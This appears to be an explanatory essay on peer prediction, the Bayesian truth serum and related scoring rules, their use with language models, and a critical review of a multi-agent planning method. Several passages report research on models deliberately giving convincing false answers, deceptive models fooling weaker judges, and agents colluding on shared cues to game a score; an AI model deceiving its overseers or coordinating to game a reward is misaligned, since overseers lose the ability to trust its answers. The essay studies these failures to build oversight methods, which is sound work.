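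The votes and the confidence are the same for both cities, so any rule that uses only these must give the same answer to both questions and get one of them wrong. Adding up the confidence on each side gives "yes" both times, by 0.36 to 0.32, while following the more confident side gives "no" both times. Prelec and colleagues prove that no rule based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even if the people answering are ideal reasoners.

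### The 2017 experiments

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, with groups of 12 to 51 people. The items covered US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and artworks whose prices people estimated. The surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21.3% less often than the majority answer. On the items where they also measured confidence, it was wrong 24.2% less often than a vote weighted by confidence.

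The improvement over majority voting was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. In the general-knowledge study, the average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the items, compared with 22% in the other studies. The method could therefore rarely differ from majority voting, because if everyone predicts 50%, the surprisingly popular answer is always the majority answer.

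The artworks show how a group's majority vote can be less accurate than a typical member. When a work was worth $100,000, a typical art professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only about 10% of the time. Each professional reasonably assumed that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this shared assumption once for each person. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by accepting a high price when only about 25% of the group voted for it.

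### Surprising answers that are wrong

People can know something that others don't, but they can also believe something false that others haven't heard of. Suppose that 10% of people think the moon landings were fake. They know that their view is unpopular and expect 20% of people to share it, while everyone else expects only 5% to. The average prediction is 6.5%, which is less than the actual 10%, so the surprisingly popular answer is that the landings were fake.

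The proof does not cover this case, because it assumes that both sides agree on how many people would believe the theory if it were true and how many would if it were false. The answers and predictions alone may not be enough to tell whether a minority is right, like the people who know about Harrisburg, or wrong, like the people who doubt the moon landings. Even when the assumptions hold, the method finds only the answer that the available evidence best supports, which can be wrong if the evidence is misleading.

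The method also can't overturn a unanimous answer, because nobody can predict that more than 100% of people will give it. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that when AI models answered the hardest set of medical questions, all eight first-round answers matched 29% of the time, and 79.0% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

New evidence was more useful in these cases. On three easier sets of questions, showing the model evidence against a unanimous answer changed the majority answer in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where the original answer was wrong and 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it was right. Merely telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 answers tested.

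### The Bayesian truth serum

The surprisingly popular rule assumes that people answer honestly, but they may have reasons not to. In 2004, Prelec proposed the *Bayesian truth serum*, a way of paying people for honest answers that nobody can check. Each person gives an answer and predicts how common every answer will be. One part of the payment rewards accurate predictions. The other part is the information score:

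information score = log(actual share of people who gave the answer / predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric average of everyone's predictions. In the Philadelphia example, it is 73.0% for "yes" and 26.2% for "no". With natural logarithms, people who answer "no" score log(0.40/0.262) = 0.42, and people who answer "yes" score log(0.60/0.730) = −0.20. An answer gets a positive score if it is more common than predicted, even if few people give it. A score for choosing between the plans of AI agents uses the same ratio of actual to predicted share.

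People have to answer before they know whether Philadelphia is the capital, so they can only estimate their scores. The table shows what they should expect if everyone else is honest.

| | Expected score for saying yes | Expected score for saying no |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence points towards yes | 0.02 | −0.33 |
| Evidence points towards no | −0.12 | 0.17 |

People do best by answering honestly, whether their evidence points towards yes or no. Someone's own evidence is a clue to what others have seen, so people whose evidence points towards no expect more "no" answers than the average prediction will suggest.

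The Bayesian truth serum requires respondents to share a prior, although the person who calculates the scores need not know it. It also requires many respondents who have conditionally independent evidence and care about their scores. Answering honestly is a respondent's best choice only if the others answer honestly too.

These assumptions fit AI models poorly, because models have no natural interest in the payment and often share training data. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, four models judged 871 code-review items. The surprisingly popular rule and every version of the truth serum were about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. But the truth-serum scores better indicated how often the chosen answers were right.

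Other results with AI models are mixed. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents two rules that account for differences and correlations between models, and both consistently did better than standard methods. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found that polling models did not consistently improve on a single answer across five benchmarks, even at 25 times the cost. Information about how others answer can help, but it does not reliably make up for a lack of knowledge.

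### Peer prediction

*Peer prediction* doesn't require people to say how others will answer. It rewards an answer for helping to predict someone else's. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes the original method, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published in 2005. One version of the score is

score = log(probability of the other agent's answer, given this agent's answer / its probability beforehand)

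This differs from paying people to agree. Suppose that 90% of items are good, and that two graders each form an impression that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If one grader gets the impression that an item is bad, the other will still get the impression that it is good 62% of the time, because bad items are rare. A grader paid a dollar for every match should therefore say "good" despite the bad impression.

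Under peer prediction, the grader should say "bad". Before anyone answers, there is a 26% chance that the other grader will say "bad". An answer of "bad" raises this to 38%, while "good" lowers it to 22%. The honest answer has an expected score of

0.62 × log(0.62/0.74) + 0.38 × log(0.38/0.26) = 0.04

Saying "good" has an expected score of −0.04. The other grader is still more likely to say "good", but an honest "bad" makes the prediction more accurate.

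The original method needs a common prior that the scorer knows, and each agent's evidence must be related to the others'. *Theorist Toolbox* describes a proposed grading scheme that did not meet the second condition. Its score did not depend on the grader's own evidence, so giving every item the same grade would have scored at least as high as grading honestly.

### Agreement on something other than the truth

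Honest answers are an *equilibrium* under peer prediction, which means that no agent can gain by being the only one to change strategy. But there are other equilibria. If both graders in the last example said "good" every time without looking, each would score log(0.78/0.74), or about 0.06 per item, while honest graders would average only 0.013.

A scorer can remove this advantage by calculating the probabilities from the answers the graders give. If everyone always says "good", the probability of that answer is 100% whether or not you know another grader's answer, so it scores zero. But, as with agreement rates, this method can't distinguish honest answers from the same answers all reversed.

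*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) solves this problem using outside information about whether more or fewer than half of the claims are true. The method estimates the error rates of other agents' answers and uses those rates to correct each agent's score. On 14 collections of human forecasts, the corrected scores tracked true accuracy better than scores from other peer-prediction methods. The method needs many similar questions, conditionally independent evidence, and agents who use the same strategy throughout.

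Independence matters because agents can coordinate on anything they all observe. Suppose half of a set of essays are good and half are long, and length is unrelated to quality. Graders who honestly judge quality and are right 80% of the time score an average of 0.07 per essay. If they instead mark every long essay "good" and every short one "bad", their answers match perfectly and they score log(1/0.5), or 0.69. AI models trained on the score could each learn to do this without planning it together. Liu and colleagues note that if agents share such side information, no scoring method can guarantee honest answers without access to the truth.

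A mistake in how agents approach a task can have the same effect. Robertson (2026), in *We Let an LLM Design Its Own Evaluation of 50 Other LLMs*, asked 50 AI agents to measure how long a journal took to reach decisions after receiving a third review. Of the 36 that finished, 31 found a median of about 45 days, while five counted from the first review instead and got about 69. A score based on how well the features of their reports predicted one another helped reveal the two groups.

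In this case the larger group had followed the instructions. If 31 agents had started from the wrong review, they would have predicted one another equally well. Robertson describes the score as measuring whether outputs share a source, not whether they are correct.

### Can experts predict laypeople?

Another approach is to look for people who can predict others' answers but whose own answers others can't predict. Kong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior*, asked university students how many times a small circle turns as it rolls once around a circle with three times its radius. Of the 217 students, 134 answered 3 and only 16 gave the right answer, 4. The small circle's centre travels around a circle with four times the small circle's radius, so it turns four times.

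Someone who works out the correct answer, 4, has probably also thought of 3 and can guess that others will stop there, while someone who answers 3 has less reason to predict 4. Kong and colleagues asked each student for an answer and a guess at what someone else would say. They counted how often each combination of answer and prediction occurred, then ranked the answers so that, as far as possible, people predicted answers ranked below their own. This put 4 first. On another question, the method ranked the correct answer first even though only three people gave it and 74 gave the most common wrong answer.

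The method assumes that less sophisticated reasoners can't produce the thinking of more sophisticated ones. It doesn't need a common prior or require experts to predict every mistake laypeople make. But someone with an eccentric false belief may also know the usual answer, while no one else can predict theirs.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in slides for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, give a simple rule for two people: Alice is the stronger expert if she predicts Bob's answer and he fails to predict hers. This works under strong assumptions, including that both are honest, share a prior and reason perfectly. Alice can make herself look like an expert by predicting Bob honestly but answering at random, so that he can't predict her answer. Qiu and colleagues therefore propose asking Alice and Bob only for their answers and having someone else make the predictions.

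### Peer prediction with language models

In their January 2026 paper, Qiu and colleagues use a third AI model, which they call the expert, to score other models' answers. For each question, the method has four steps:

1. Several models answer the question separately.
2. The expert estimates the probability of one model's answer without seeing any other answer to the question.
3. It estimates the probability again after seeing a second model's answer.
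4. The second model's score is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.

The process repeats for different pairs of models. The expert also sees both models' answers to a few earlier questions, so it can learn how they usually respond. It doesn't have to judge which answer is right.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives the models higher scores. If their priors differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when the groups of models and experts are large and diverse enough. These results apply to models that try to maximise their scores. The experiments test whether the scores identify good answers from ordinary models.

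The experiments used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and models with up to 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size. In one test, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on deceptive answers and then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of its lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Retraining on the direct judgments of a 7-billion-parameter model was less effective.

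In another test, Qiu and colleagues told some copies of a model to give convincing false answers. Models that judged these answers directly did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the size of the expert. They suggest that a strong expert can often work out the answer alone, so another model's answer makes little difference to its prediction. A weak expert depends more on that answer, so its prediction changes more depending on whether the answer is honest or misleading.

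The table shows how closely three kinds of score tracked whether individual answers were correct. The models that answered had between 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Size of the scoring model | Peer prediction | Consistency | Direct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

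These are correlations, and Qiu and colleagues point out that such figures tend to be low when answers are simply right or wrong. Peer prediction did best with a small expert, but with the largest expert it tended to give wrong answers higher scores. Someone who used only the scores would not know they had chosen a bad expert. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing possible experts on a few questions with known answers.

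The method also worked better in some subjects than in others. They found a correlation between average scores and average accuracy of about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suggest that models' priors may differ less in scientific and technical subjects. Models may also share more misconceptions about general knowledge, which would make wrong answers easier to predict.

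An agent who knows something that nobody else knows may have no reason to report it, because doing so may not help to predict anyone's answer. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and varied group, so that no agent can be sure of being the only one who knows. A varied group should also make collusion harder, but they describe these remedies as heuristics, not robust solutions.

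The paper's tests with several deceptive models show how much an answer's score depends on the other agents. With four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one model was deceptive but higher when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two of the four models were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

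## A test with planning agents that hold different memories

An AI agent that answers questions with a search engine must choose each search before it knows whether the information is available. In one test, such an agent kept looking for a complete list of whistleblowers at Theranos, the blood-testing company, and their connections to senior US officials. The searches ran correctly but found no authoritative list, so the plan was bound to fail however well the agent carried it out. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution*, try to avoid such plans without an answer key. Their method looks for plans whose ratings stay stable when the raters have different information, and it records disagreements about plans as lasting warnings.

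### How the method chooses a plan

The system has three agents that all run on the same AI model. A planner proposes a goal and an action, such as a web search. An executor carries out the action with one of five tools, and a diagnoser judges whether the result meets the plan. They repeat this until the diagnoser decides they have enough evidence to answer the question, or until they have done ten rounds.

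All three agents see the question, a description of each role and the evidence from successful steps. Each also has a private memory. The planner's contains only failed steps, the diagnoser's only successful steps, and the executor's both.

In each round, the system chooses a plan as follows:

1. The planner proposes nine candidate plans.
2. Each agent rates every plan's feasibility from 1 to 5.
3. Each agent predicts how the other two would rate every plan.
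4. The system turns these ratings and predictions into a score and selects the plan with the highest one.

For each plan, an agent's score is

log(the agent's own rating / the average rating it predicts from the other two)

The plan's score is the average of the three agents' scores. For example, an agent that rates a plan 4 and predicts ratings of 4 and 2 from the others has a score of log(4/3), or 0.29 with natural logarithms. The ratio of actual to predicted ratings resembles the information score in the Bayesian truth serum.

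The system then compares the selected plan with the one that the planner itself rated highest. If they differ, the diagnoser writes a short *constraint*, which stays in the planner's memory for the remaining rounds. In the Theranos case, the diagnoser warned the planner not to assume it could get information from inaccessible sources, and told it to choose a goal it could verify. The planner then limited itself to confirmed whistleblowers, and the system completed the task.

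### Results on six sets of questions

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six existing benchmarks. Bamboogle, 2Wiki, HotpotQA and Musique contain questions that require several facts, GAIA has open-ended tasks that require tools, and MedQA has questions from medical licensing exams. Another AI model, GPT-4o, compared the answers with an answer key, which the agents did not have. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs.

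| Benchmark | Questions | No repair | Full method | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 125 | 48.3% | 58.1% | 9.9 |
| 2Wiki | 200 | 39.0% | 51.8% | 12.8 |
| HotpotQA | 100 | 48.3% | 61.0% | 12.7 |
| Musique | 200 | 9.3% | 17.3% | 8.0 |
| GAIA | 127 | 7.1% | 15.2% | 8.1 |
| MedQA | 300 | 67.1% | 74.1% | 7.0 |

The average gain over the system without repair was 9.75 percentage points, from 36.5% to 46.3%. Two other repair methods gained less. Letting the planner rewrite a plan it judged faulty raised the average to 39.4%, and returning the whole system to an earlier step raised it to 41.6%. Wang and colleagues had to write their own versions of both because the original code was not available.

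The main tests used Qwen3-Coder-30B. On four of the benchmarks, the method also improved accuracy by an average of about 11 points with each of two other models, Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. Every accuracy figure for these two models matches a whole number of correct answers, which suggests each comes from a single run. But the method beat all three alternatives on every benchmark with both models, so its advantage is unlikely to be luck.

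The system without repair had rather low scores to begin with, however. It follows an earlier design called AgentFlow. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (2025) reports higher scores for AgentFlow on all six benchmarks, with a model of only 7 billion parameters and no extra training. On five of them, those scores were also higher than the full method's. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues used a different model, replaced the Google search service and blocked some websites that might have revealed the answers. But some of the gain may come from making up for weaker searches, and it might be smaller in a system that started out stronger.

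### What each part contributes

The full method selects plans by their score and writes constraints. Wang and colleagues also tested the system with neither part and with selection alone. In a separate comparison, they selected plans by the plain average of the three agents' ratings instead of the score. They apparently kept the constraints when they tested plain averaging, because the comparison's results for selecting by score are identical to the full method's.

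| Benchmark | Neither part | Selection by score alone | Selection by score, with constraints | Selection by plain average, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 45.87% | 46.67% | 58.13% | 56.27% |
| 2Wiki | 40.00% | 36.83% | 51.83% | 52.33% |
| HotpotQA | 51.33% | 49.00% | 61.00% | 50.67% |
| GAIA | 10.24% | 10.24% | 15.22% | 11.55% |
| Average | 36.9% | 35.7% | 46.5% | 42.7% |

Selection by score did not help on its own. Over three runs, it produced three more correct answers out of 375 on Bamboogle, 19 fewer out of 600 on 2Wiki, seven fewer out of 300 on HotpotQA and the same number on GAIA. It averaged 35.7% across the four benchmarks, the same as the original system without repair. Adding the constraints then raised accuracy by 5 to 15 points.

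Chance could account for the small changes but probably not for the large ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which is by a different Wang, gives a rule of thumb for comparing two AI systems on the same questions. If they are right on about a share p of N questions, the typical error in the difference between them is

√(p(1 − p) / N)

This comes to 5 points for HotpotQA, 4.5 for Bamboogle, 3.5 for 2Wiki and 2.7 for GAIA. The rule is for single runs, and averaging three runs makes the error somewhat smaller. All four changes from selection alone are below these figures, and the gains from adding constraints are about two to four times these figures. The comparisons are rough because *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that standard error bars are unreliable for small sets of questions.

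Wang and colleagues think selection alone makes the planner too cautious on tasks that require a lot of searching, and that the constraints turn this caution into useful guidance. That is possible, but the results would be the same if only the constraints were useful, not the score.

The score could also predict which plans work even if using it to select plans doesn't raise accuracy. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) studied a model that watches an agent and steps in when it predicts failure. Stepping in rescues some attempts but disrupts others that would have succeeded. Even perfect predictions would have raised success by at most 4 to 8 points. It would therefore be worth checking whether plans with higher scores work more often, separately from whether selecting them improves the final answers.

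The comparison with plain averaging is the best evidence for the score. When both rules are used with constraints, they differ by less than two points on Bamboogle and 2Wiki, but the score does 3.7 points better on GAIA and 10.3 points better on HotpotQA. Wang and colleagues suggest that averaging hides disagreements between agents on harder tasks. However, the HotpotQA result is based on only 100 questions. Changing the selection rule also changes the constraints, because the diagnoser writes a constraint only when the selected plan differs from the planner's favourite. The plain average includes the planner's own rating, so it probably selects the favourite more often and leads to fewer constraints.

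Another test varied the number of candidate plans from one to nine. Accuracy rose throughout, with the biggest improvement between one and three. The test doesn't separate the two parts either, because with one candidate the selected plan is always the planner's favourite, so the system never writes a constraint.

### Does the score measure stability?

An evaluation is stable if it changes little when the evaluator's evidence changes. The score does not measure stability, as a few hypothetical plans show. In each row, all three agents give the plan the same rating and make the same prediction.

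| Plan | Each agent's rating | Rating it predicts from the others | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 0.41 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 1.61 |

Plan A gets top marks from everyone, as everyone expects, but scores lower than plan B, whose mediocre rating is slightly better than predicted. Plan A also ties with plan C, which everyone considers nearly hopeless. Plan D has the highest possible score and the largest gap between ratings and predictions. A measure of stability would penalize a gap in either direction, but this score rewards plans for being rated better than predicted.

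If the choice were between A and B, the system would select B. Because the planner preferred A, the diagnoser would treat that preference as a sign of poor judgement and write a constraint, even though all three agents rated A higher.

The predictions cause a further problem. To predict the planner's rating, the executor takes on the planner's role description but keeps its own memory. Each agent's score therefore compares ratings that use the same memory and differ only in the role. Suppose the agents rate another plan like this:

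| Memory | Rating as planner | Rating as executor | Rating as diagnoser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Executor's | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Diagnoser's | 5 | 5 | 5 |

This could happen if the planner's record of failures made the plan look hopeless and the diagnoser's record of successes made it look certain to work. The rating depends entirely on the agent's memory, so it is as unstable as the scale allows. But each agent predicts that the others will agree with it, so the score is the average of log(1/1), log(3/3) and log(5/5), which is 0, the same as Plan A's.

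In the first round, when all the private memories are still empty, the score is higher when the roles agree. If a role leads to the same rating whichever agent takes it on, the score is 0 when all three roles lead to the same rating and negative when they don't. For example, ratings of 5, 3 and 1 would give −0.16. But the ratings in all three roles are based on the same information, and a plan that everyone rates 5 still gets the same score as one that everyone rates 1.

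The rating scale may add to the difficulty because it has no level for a plan that is clear and precise but looks for something that isn't available, such as the list of Theranos whistleblowers. A plan gets a 5 if it is coherent and precise and specifies its tools well enough to reach the goal in principle, and a 1 if it is vague or poorly matched to its goal. Ratings could therefore be stable because the plan is well written.

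### Imagining what another agent knows

An agent might still make good predictions if it could set aside its own memory when playing another role. Many AI models have difficulty doing this. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) had models play characters who lacked some of the information given to the models. In one scene, a character who knows no Spanish listens to two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror hidden in a warehouse. The character should have nothing to report, but tells a companion about the mirror.

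Each scene had a twin with a different hidden fact, so Zhang could subtract lucky guesses. Across 11 models with freely available weights, characters used what was said in a language they didn't understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, and speech they couldn't hear 72 points more often. Most of these models used the hidden facts even though they could correctly say, when asked directly, what the character had heard or understood. Five of six proprietary models rarely used the hidden facts, so stronger models may be better at avoiding this error. However, one of those five used them more often when the format of the scene changed.

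Giving the model only what the character had observed solved the problem. The planning system could do the same by giving an agent another agent's actual memory along with its role. It could also skip the predictions and directly compare the three ratings it already has from agents with different memories. Agreement between those ratings would still be weaker evidence than agreement between separate models, because agents that run on one model tend to share its mistakes.

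### Where the constraints get their information

Wang and colleagues describe their method as working without external supervision. It doesn't use correct answers, but it receives feedback from the world whenever a tool returns a result. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, explain why this feedback matters. They divide a planner's risk of failure into the part that remains even if it makes the best use of its information and the part that comes from using that information badly. Reviewing the same reports again can reduce only the second part, while consulting a new source can also reduce the first.

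Both example constraints that Wang and colleagues print followed disappointing tool results. One is from the Theranos case. In the other, the planner assumed it could read a page on ScienceDirect, a website for scientific articles, but the tool returned nothing usable. The constraint was that the planner should not assume other routes would work without checking them. An agent could have learned this from the failed request, without anyone rating a plan or predicting a rating.

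Agents can benefit from such lessons without comparing their views with anyone else's. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trained agents to try a task several times and learn from earlier attempts. On Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, agents succeeded 34.8% of the time with only a record of their past attempts and 56.4% of the time with only their own written reflections on those attempts. The gain from using reflections instead of the record was 11 points on Minesweeper and 3.5 points on an online shopping task. The constraints may likewise work because they give the planner a short, clear lesson instead of a long list of failures.

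Lasting lessons can also preserve mistakes. *Honest Lying* (2026) warns that an agent that wrongly concludes an approach always fails will never try it again. If the ScienceDirect page had been down for only a minute, a constraint against using it could have kept the planner away from a good source. According to *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), deleting a bad lesson may not be enough, because the agent's records still contain actions the lesson influenced, and the agent can draw the same wrong conclusion from them again. The results on the six benchmarks suggest that the constraints helped more often than they hurt, at least over the ten rounds a task could last.

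### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The experiment is good evidence for the full method, but it gives little support to stability as a signal. Selecting plans by the score did not improve accuracy on its own, and the score doesn't measure how ratings change with memory. The missing test is one that keeps the constraints and changes only what prompts them. The planner would always carry out its own favourite plan, and the diagnoser would write the same number of constraints in each of three versions:

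- In the first, it would write a constraint when the score favoured a different plan, as it does now.
- In the second, it would compare the planner's favourite with another candidate picked at random.
- In the third, it would write constraints only after failed tool results and would see no ratings.

If all three versions were about equally accurate, the written lessons would explain the gain and the score would be unnecessary. If the first version were clearly more accurate than the others, the score would add useful information, though that information might not be about stability.

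A fourth version could test stability itself by having one agent rate each plan three times in the same role, once with each of the three memories. The diagnoser would write a constraint when the ratings of the planner's favourite varied more than those of another plan with an equally high average. The extra ratings would take little time, since a model call takes about 3 seconds in this system, compared with about 80 for a Google search.
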